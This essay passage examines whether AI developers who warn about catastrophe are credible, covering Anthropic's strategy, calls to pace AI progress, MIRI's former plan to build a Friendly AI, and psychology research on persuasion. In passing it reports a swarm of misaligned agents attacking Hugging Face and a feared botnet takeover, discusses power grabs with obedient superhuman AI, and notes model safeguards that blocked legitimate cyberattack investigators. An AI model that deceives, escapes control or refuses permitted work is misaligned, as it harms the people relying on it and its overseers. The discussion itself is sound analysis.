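He was right to worry about the pressure. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. In print, Anthropic had promised only to make every effort to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, which a company can say it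 is still doing while it sells the best model in the world.

### What builders know that outsiders don't

Some of Anthropic's founders have a good record of predicting AI progress. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its makers add data and computing power, and the same team later led the training of GPT-3. This record supports their warning that extremely capable AI may arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence for their warning that such AI might escape human control, because nobody has yet been able to check a prediction of that kind.

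People also keep their expertise when they stop building. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings carried more weight after he left Google, if anything, and Jacob Coxon's resignation drew more attention than most things Anthropic has published. Expertise is therefore a reason to listen to people who have built AI, whether or not they still do. Their knowledge goes out of date, though, and they no longer see everything that current staff can.

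By late 2026, insiders could see much more than outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

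This is strong evidence that access matters, but METR obtained it without building anything. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on the investigation, and their colleague Ajeya Cotra then concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". An outsider with enough access can evidently give a warning that a company's own staff might find awkward to give.

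But METR had this access on Anthropic's terms. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A builder does not need permission to study its own models. However, if the law gave independent evaluators the same access as employees, as Amodei now proposes, builders would lose much of this advantage.

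### The race to the top

Matuschak had asked why rivals would pay attention. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", which he explained most fully on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He meant showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and the public can supervise developers better if it has detailed analyses of the risks.

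Competition for staff is his most concrete example. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He wrote that after a few candidates have said so, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He said customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

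The mechanism is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the story can't be checked, because the practice is identified only as X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but suspected that some candidates praise X to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much X matters.

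Safety frameworks are a better test because companies publish them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic said that more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and described its own policy as the first of its kind.

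Anthropic can fairly claim some of the credit for the policy. METR, which does not develop AI, had helped to work out the idea, and the British and South Korean governments asked companies for such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic showed that a company could operate under the policy. An outsider would probably have found this the hardest part to do, because rivals could have dismissed an untested proposal as impractical.

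The frameworks have lasted, but companies have weakened or dropped some of the strictest promises in them. They can evidently copy exceptions from each other's safety rules as well as safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, also because of competitors.

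Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. These laws make it harder for developers to stop publishing them. If Anthropic's example made the laws easier to pass by showing legislators that compliance was affordable, they may be the most durable result of the race to the top.

Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to pull its rivals upward, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and encourages others to do both, although its "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can influence others from second place, though Amodei says the influence is weaker there. Whether the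 extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed depends on how much weaker it is in second place, and neither man offers a way to measure that.

### Whom governments consult

Governments consult the companies that build AI. In May 2023 the White House invited the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss AI's risks, and that July it announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. In September 2026 it reached another voluntary accord with AI companies, this time on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the accord called for steps similar to his proposal that month for embedded evaluators.

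But the guest lists suggest that a company's size mattered more than its concern about safety. Meta and Nvidia also signed the 2026 accord, and neither is known for warning about extinction. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. If Anthropic had built equally good models and never mentioned catastrophe, it would probably have received the same invitations.

Supporters of building can reply that someone will fill those seats and that it is better if some of the people in them are worried. But officials may still value a safety-focused developer mainly as an important company, and may treat its warnings as they would any industry's views on its own regulation.

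Legislators sometimes hear from people who don't sell AI, too. When Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the other two witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university professors. Their expertise was enough to get them invited. A small campaign group with no famous scientists and no product would find it harder to get an invitation.

Advocates can also be heard without being believed. According to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration's restrictions on Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend that model and Mythos 5 for several weeks. By imposing them, the administration showed that it was willing to limit advanced AI, but it did so with few rules and little transparency, and it did not adopt Anthropic's view of how fast the industry should move.

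### Two calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

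The letter attracted enormous publicity, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. Altman said it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The letter had more success in Europe, where members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act said they shared some of its concerns and called for a world summit on AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) still argues that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then". He reasons that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year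 or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of the 2023 letter could answer that a pause might also have given governments time to write rules before companies had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

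1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
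3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of verifying it.

Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. This appears to be excellent evidence for the case for building, because one chief executive obtained within days what tens of thousands of outsiders had failed to get in 2023.

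The comparison makes Amodei look better than it should, however, because he asked for much less. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas the 2023 letter called on companies to stop. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

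Altman had also begun to change his mind before Amodei wrote. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the Hugging Face attack had rattled him and that he had said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The same month, employees of the leading developers published their letter about slowing automated AI development, though The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a pause either. The attack and the pressure from staff probably explain at least as much of the change since 2023 as Amodei's standing does.

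Amodei's standing did little to persuade governments. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei welcomed steps by Washington and Beijing towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Trump's refusal also made the endorsements easier to make. A chief executive who said he would slow down if everyone else did was unlikely to have to do so while the government opposed the idea and competition law discouraged private agreements. Altman's promise on evaluators is better evidence that Amodei influenced a rival, because OpenAI could keep it without waiting for anyone else.

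### What the companies did by the end of November

Anthropic did the most. It began working with embedded evaluators and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

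Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the original date or see training begin. Anthropic had also released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the critic noted that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, and he accepted that something had been moved. The delay is therefore easier to believe than most claims AI companies make about their own restraint.

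It was also fairly small. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make as much progress in twelve months as it used to make in about 1.7 years. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller-scale research had continued and would make up part of the lost time. Still, he was right that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

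OpenAI said its September pause in training had come at a "real competitive cost". It announced even more powerful models in the following months, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. Google showed the least sign of slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google did not break a promise, because those models must have been well advanced by September and Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing products. But Hassabis's support had no visible effect on what his company released.

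Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence and would evolve over time. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explained that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would publish its own progress on that measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

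Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought the headline belonged in a satirical newspaper. "If only there was someone who could do something about it," he wrote. The joke is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused some of its training, but Altman and Brockman did not ask for a law. In the same statement, OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, a problem that voluntary standards would not solve.

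## The case that advocates should not build

Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money is cited in the Bitcoin white paper, began arguing against the Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI in 2004. He shared its fear of superhuman AI but thought the institute might do more good by publicising the danger and studying ways to make people more intelligent. He returned to the subject in posts on Less Wrong between 2011 and 2013, and again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025), where he said many of his arguments also apply to the companies now racing to build AI.

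### Why a small team should not trust itself

A common answer to doubters inside the institute was that it should at least find out whether a Friendly AI was feasible. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Wei Dai replied that even finding out was dangerous unless the investigators were unusually rational. They might overrate their ability, become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers, or press on because of the years they had already spent. If the team decided to give up, some members might disagree and leave to start their own project, taking dangerous knowledge with them.

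Something like this last possibility later happened when Anthropic's founders took what they had learned at OpenAI and started a competitor, although OpenAI had not decided to give up.

In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), Wei Dai doubted that anyone designing a Friendly AI could meet very high standards of proof. Carl Shulman had expected a good team to demand such standards and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Dai argued that the designers would have to make philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world forever, and that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", and that he wasn't worried about wasted donations.

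Yudkowsky answered that the philosophers who can't agree about free will seemed to him like "entirely different sorts of creatures", so he could infer little about his own chances from their failures. This is a weak reply, because someone who was overconfident about philosophy would probably say the same. Another participant argued more convincingly that people might not need to settle these questions first, since they could build machines that left their owners in control and able to keep thinking.

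Wei Dai learned to distrust proofs of safety from his work in cryptography. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite rival teams to attack them. Even so, some systems with published proofs of security were found to be insecure years later, because a proof relied on a false assumption. A small team building AI quickly and in secret would get much less scrutiny.

The team's checks would have to be very good, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 designs the team might produce are safe, and its checks approve all 100. If the checks also approve 90 of the 900 unsafe designs, an approved design is only about 53% likely to be safe. To raise that to 99%, the checks could approve only one of the 900. The team would also need to know that its checks were that good, which is hard if the team has blind spots.

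In 2025 Wei Dai concluded that the plan had been either pointless, because a cautious team would never have been sure enough to switch its AI on, or reckless, because a team that switched it on anyway would have been risking everyone's lives. He thought this was true even if making AI safe had turned out to be technically easy, because a small team could not have known that it had found every problem.

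### Asking the world for its trust

If the plan had worked, a small group would have gained the power to change or destroy the world. Wei Dai thought most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to go ahead without their consent. He compared his objection to the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it.

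An organisation that both warns about AI and builds it has to convince people that superhuman AI is extremely dangerous and that the organisation is fit to make it. An advocate who doesn't build AI has to convince them only of the danger, which is an advantage with anyone suspicious of concentrated power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar objection to today's companies. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argued that even if a company secretly built a superhuman AI that did what it was told, a tiny group of people could use it to take over the American government. He hoped they would share their power instead, but he didn't want everyone to depend on their goodwill.

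Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai's 2025 post because he felt somebody should argue the other side. He described his comment as about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He agreed that a small team would rely on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden problems, gain too much power and act without the world's permission. But he expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and thought a large international project would have the same faults. He had understood MIRI's pitch to be that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. On that view, a critic can't refute the plan just by listing its defects and has to offer a better one.

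Wei Dai's alternative was to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, and to try to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes pointed out that existing geniuses have done more to advance unfriendly AI than Friendly AI. He expected that additional geniuses would speed up both and bring about the same result sooner.

Byrnes was right to ask for a comparison, and Wei Dai's alternative looks weak, because it would take decades and somebody would still have to hold AI back in the meantime. But Byrnes's defence does little to make an organisation more credible. People who don't trust MIRI to remake the world won't trust it more just because an international project might be equally bad.

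### Whether racing weakens a later plea to stop

Wei Dai also blamed MIRI's plan for encouraging others to race. Shane Legg learned of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind ten years later after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Wei Dai thought the race then made it very hard for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and money.

Byrnes thought this confused Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to talk loudly about how important superhuman AI would be. The talk and the introduction were part of the second, and he could have done both without ever planning to build anything. Byrnes also doubted that Demis Hassabis started DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis thought MIRI would never build powerful AI at all.

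A tweet by Sam Altman fits Byrnes's account. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been biased, since Yudkowsky is a critic. But if he was even partly right, advocates who don't build AI can also start a race, because anyone who hears that superhuman AI is possible and enormously powerful may decide to build it.

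Some evidence suggests that people worried about AI neglected the option of stopping. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published a few months before the 2023 pause letter, described a notable lack of interest in slowing AI among safety researchers, though its author said she was seeing only her own corner of a large community. It is harder to show that MIRI's plan caused this neglect. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had chosen to build partly because it thought a treaty would be hard to enforce, so pessimism about stopping may have led to the race.

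In 2013, Wei Dai complained to MIRI that it was pushing hard to recruit people for Friendly AI research but making almost no effort to interest them in strategy. He worried that some recruits would drift into capability research, because a problem in Friendly AI might require them to solve a capability problem first. Luke Muehlhauser replied that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy and that MIRI had paid Shulman to work on strategy for years.

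One person in the 2025 discussion had signed the Statement on Superintelligence but still thought it might be right to build AGI first if somebody else was about to, provided the builder really knew how to align it. This surprised Wei Dai. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want a ban and also plan for its failure. But a government considering a ban would have reason to ask whether the ban's supporters intended to keep a team ready to build AGI, and rival developers would certainly ask.

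### Whether MIRI ever meant to build

Wei Dai first described MIRI's old plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks" (risks to humanity's survival). Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and in his experience they were trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a public research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. Wei Dai changed the phrase to "a world-altering Friendly AI".

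The early evidence supports Wei Dai. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that as a research fellow he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In a discussion titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reply from MIRI's side defined success as "actually constructing an FAI". An Open Philanthropy transcript from October 2013 shows Holden Karnofsky still asking whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own AI or about producing research that anyone could use.

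MIRI's own leaders disagreed about whether it should build AI. Muehlhauser told Wei Dai that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should eventually build a Friendly AI, and thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of doing so before the rest of the world built AGI. When they rewrote MIRI's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised on language that allowed it to build a superhuman AI "as necessary".

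The later evidence is less clear. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled discussions there about "pivotal acts", actions large enough to end the danger from other people's AI. One example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. She had suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, and was told the act had to be much bigger. Habryka replied that there is an enormous difference between planning to carry out such an act and advising whoever builds powerful AI to do it.

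After rereading the old discussions, Habryka conceded that he was more convinced people had seriously debated building a Friendly AI. He also found it plausible that MIRI had leaned further towards building during the four or five years when it kept most of its research confidential, a period he understood less well. MIRI therefore seems to have meant to build until at least 2013, and its later plans are uncertain. If people who spent years around MIRI can't agree on what it was planning, an official or journalist is unlikely to find out.

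### MIRI's turn to campaigning

In January 2024 MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, so it would focus on policy and public communication to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

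The book's companion site rejects the idea behind the original plan. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues that the winner's character makes no difference because researchers understand AI so poorly, and that an AI doesn't automatically take on the preferences of the people closest to it.

The change removes an obvious reason to suspect MIRI's motives and makes its message simpler, since MIRI no longer has to explain why its own AI would be an exception. But MIRI changed course mainly because alignment proved too hard, which leaves Wei Dai's other objections unanswered. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether MIRI would want to build again if it found a solution it trusted.

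Campaigning did not protect MIRI from ridicule either. In September 2025 *The Atlantic* ran Adam Becker's essay about Yudkowsky and Soares under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". So an organisation can have no product, demand that the whole industry stop, and still be accused of helping it.

### Leaving a developer

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public in May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. His praise makes it hard to dismiss his warnings as the complaints of a disgruntled employee. His explanation also suggests that even a famous scientist on good terms with his employer did not feel entirely free to speak while he worked there.

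Leaving Google was relatively easy for Hinton, who was 75 and already famous. An advocate who had never built AI could be as independent as he was, but would lack his technical record.

Kokotajlo had more to lose, because OpenAI could have taken back his equity when he refused to promise not to criticise the company. After a public scandal, OpenAI dropped the condition, and he kept the equity. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Scott Alexander said Kokotajlo had "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars in order to say what he believed". Alexander called this an incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence, and said it helped persuade him to join Kokotajlo's forecasting project.

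Risking that much money for a claim is a strong sign of honesty, since few people would do it if they thought the claim was false. It is much weaker evidence of competence, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. But Kokotajlo's background shows that an insider doesn't have to be a builder. He worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI without training its models.

Both men, like Jacob Coxon in 2026, became more independent by leaving. But people can signal their independence this way only once, and they have to join a developer first. Nobody could have resigned in protest if everyone worried about AI had stayed away from the companies.

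### Doing both at once

Elon Musk registered the company that became xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which he signed. When he announced xAI to the public in July, he said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic.

Elon Musk may have sincerely wanted the pause, since he had been warning about AI for years. But he was starting a competitor that still had to hire staff and buy chips, and it would have gained a great deal if OpenAI had stopped for six months, so critics of the pause letter could easily attribute his signature to self-interest. That motive doesn't explain why Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and most of the thousands of others signed.

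Some of the suspicion fell on the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't build AI. Reuters, citing the European Union's register of lobbyists, reported that the institute got most of its money from the Musk Foundation. By then the institute had received far more from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

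The research group Epoch AI harmed its reputation by concealing a tie to a developer. Epoch measures trends in AI and has taken money from donors who worry about the technology, though it is not a campaigning organisation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had produced with outside mathematicians. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians had not known.

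Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In April 2025 he and two other former Epoch employees founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Habryka wrote that this seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into capability research.

Besiroglu and his co-founders had not been warning that AI would kill people, so the charge of building what they call dangerous doesn't apply to them. Their move mattered because donors had supported Epoch to help people understand and prepare for AI, and some of its expertise went into speeding AI up. Epoch also hid its financial arrangement with OpenAI, which gave people a reason to wonder what else it hadn't told them. It could have accepted the money openly, as many testing organisations do, and readers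 could have taken that into account.

### What abstaining costs

Advocates who don't build AI give up money and access. MIRI spends a few million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. This shortage hurt Wei Dai's own proposals. He complained that the safeguards people suggested for a Friendly AI team would at least double the resources it needed, and groups that sell nothing rarely have those resources.

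Outsiders also depend on developers for their tools. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj quoted investigators who had tried to analyse a cyberattack with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. A safety researcher studying dangerous behaviour could run into the same problem, and freely available models are usually somewhat weaker than the best ones.

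Expertise is easier to replace than access to unreleased models, because former insiders bring it with them and universities train plenty of people who understand AI.

### Whether critics notice the difference

Critics often treat advocates who don't build AI as part of the industry, and they have some reason to. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which has funded both MIRI and Epoch AI, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI then, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Karnofsky works there too.

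The shared houses and donors show that the funder of much non-building advocacy was very close to the people who later founded Anthropic, though they don't show that anyone took orders from a company. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of a network of AI advisers in Washington. Critics told *Politico* that the network's focus on distant catastrophes could benefit leading AI companies.

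OpenAI suspected Encode AI of working for a rival even though the advocacy group doesn't build AI. In 2025 OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode, which had supported Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company, and an OpenAI executive publicly questioned who was paying for the group's work. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

Some ties between advocates and developers involve hardly any money. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the "MisAnthropic" statement, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. Anyone who wants to dismiss the statement can still point out that he was advising one of Anthropic's competitors.

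Advocates who publicly attack AI developers are harder to suspect of working for them. It would be odd for Anthropic to use MIRI as a front when Soares says nobody will survive if the company succeeds. Advocates can also reduce suspicion by publishing their donors' names and refusing money from people who hold shares in AI companies, though refusing that money would rule out some of the richest people who take the danger seriously.

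Even an advocate with no such ties might not be believed. Wei Dai wrote in *Against "AI risk"* that the Singularity Institute and Less Wrong sometimes gave the impression of being a doomsday cult. His remedy was to stop concentrating on one particular catastrophe, which is unrelated to who builds AI. Dai opposed the institute's plan, but in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he looked for unflattering reasons why people might reject it and concluded that he couldn't trust any of its critics, including himself.

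## What surveys and experiments show

Critics, donors and former employees make up most of the people who have described their reactions to organisations that both warn about AI and build it. They follow the subject far more closely than most listeners do. Psychologists have been testing ordinary listeners since at least the early 1950s, typically by giving everyone the same message, varying what they learn about the speaker, and comparing their responses. Most of the speakers in these experiments have had no connection to AI.

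### Arguing against one's own interest

In a classic experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview about whether the courts should be stricter or more lenient (*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, 1966). Some thought the speaker was a convicted criminal, and others thought he was a respected official. When the criminal argued for leniency, he persuaded almost nobody. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Evidently, someone with a terrible reputation can be convincing if he argues for something that would hurt him.

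In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had participants read a speech by a political candidate attacking a company for polluting a river. Participants found the speech more persuasive, and the candidate less biased, when he had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when he was an environmentalist speaking to other environmentalists. The researchers distinguished knowledge bias, in which a speaker's background distorts what he believes, from reporting bias, in which he adjusts what he says to suit his audience.

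Anthropic's staff could have both biases. They work among people who expect superhuman AI soon, which may affect what they believe, and the company's executives have to please investors and officials. If the 1978 result applies to AI, a warning from Anthropic should be more convincing when it is given to investors than when it is given to safety researchers. But investors know that the law requires companies to disclose risks, so they could attribute a warning in a prospectus to that requirement.

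A speaker can also seem both honest and biased. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020), Wallace, Wegener and Petty argued that earlier researchers had confused bias with untrustworthiness, and that each affects credibility separately. Jacob Coxon's testimony that Anthropic's staff believe their warnings may therefore convince people that the company is sincere, but not that it is independent.

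These experiments are an imperfect guide to AI companies because the speakers in them had obvious interests, such as a criminal's interest in lenient courts. But David Sacks and Dario Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic gains or loses by its warnings, and the experiments don't show which view most listeners would take.

### Hypocrites who admit it

People might also distrust a safety-focused developer because it seems hypocritical. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and three colleagues, then at Yale, reports five studies of why people dislike hypocrites.

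In the first study in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants read stories about misconduct such as doping in a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to engage in it. In the third, participants thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of someone who did it and lied about it.

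Jordan and her colleagues concluded that people treat condemnation as a sign of good conduct and dislike hypocrites for sending that signal falsely. Their fourth study tested this with "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing. In the fifth study, hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious fault got no credit for it, which showed that the confession had to be relevant.

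On this theory, Anthropic should suffer little for building AI while warning about it, because it has never hidden that it builds AI. It is more exposed to the charge in the "MisAnthropic" statement that it is less careful than it claims. The fifth study suggests that Anthropic couldn't answer that charge by being frank about something else. Amodei's remark that ranking AI companies among the major risks was "somewhat awkward" for him doesn't excuse the company for dropping its commitment to pause.

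Being honest about one's compromises may also hurt a speaker. In 2023 Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine published research on people who take nuanced but realistic moral positions, such as admitting that dishonesty is sometimes acceptable. In its summary, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology says that hypocrisy has bad consequences for a speaker but that admitting to moral nuance has worse ones. Jordan's honest hypocrites accepted the rule and confessed to breaking it. Anthropic is closer to the people in the 2023 research, because it says that building dangerous AI can be right if the builder is careful enough. Listeners may be more willing to forgive someone who admits to breaking a rule than someone who claims to be an exception to it.

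Both sets of studies measured opinions of a person's character. Someone can despise a runner who takes drugs and still believe him when he says the drugs are dangerous. The misconduct in Jordan's stories was also plainly wrong, while many people see nothing wrong with building AI.

### Climate researchers who use too much energy

Climate researchers with large carbon footprints are a closer parallel, because they add to the danger they warn about. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber first studied such researchers in two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Each participant read one of 18 descriptions of a researcher who advised people to save energy. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, participants gave researchers who used little energy at home an average of +0.55 and those who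 used a lot an average of 0.00.

Frequent flying hurt a researcher's credibility less than a wasteful home did. The psychologists suggested that many participants might excuse flying because the job seemed to require it. Anthropic similarly argues that serious safety research requires frontier models, and people who accept that argument may be more forgiving of the company for building them.

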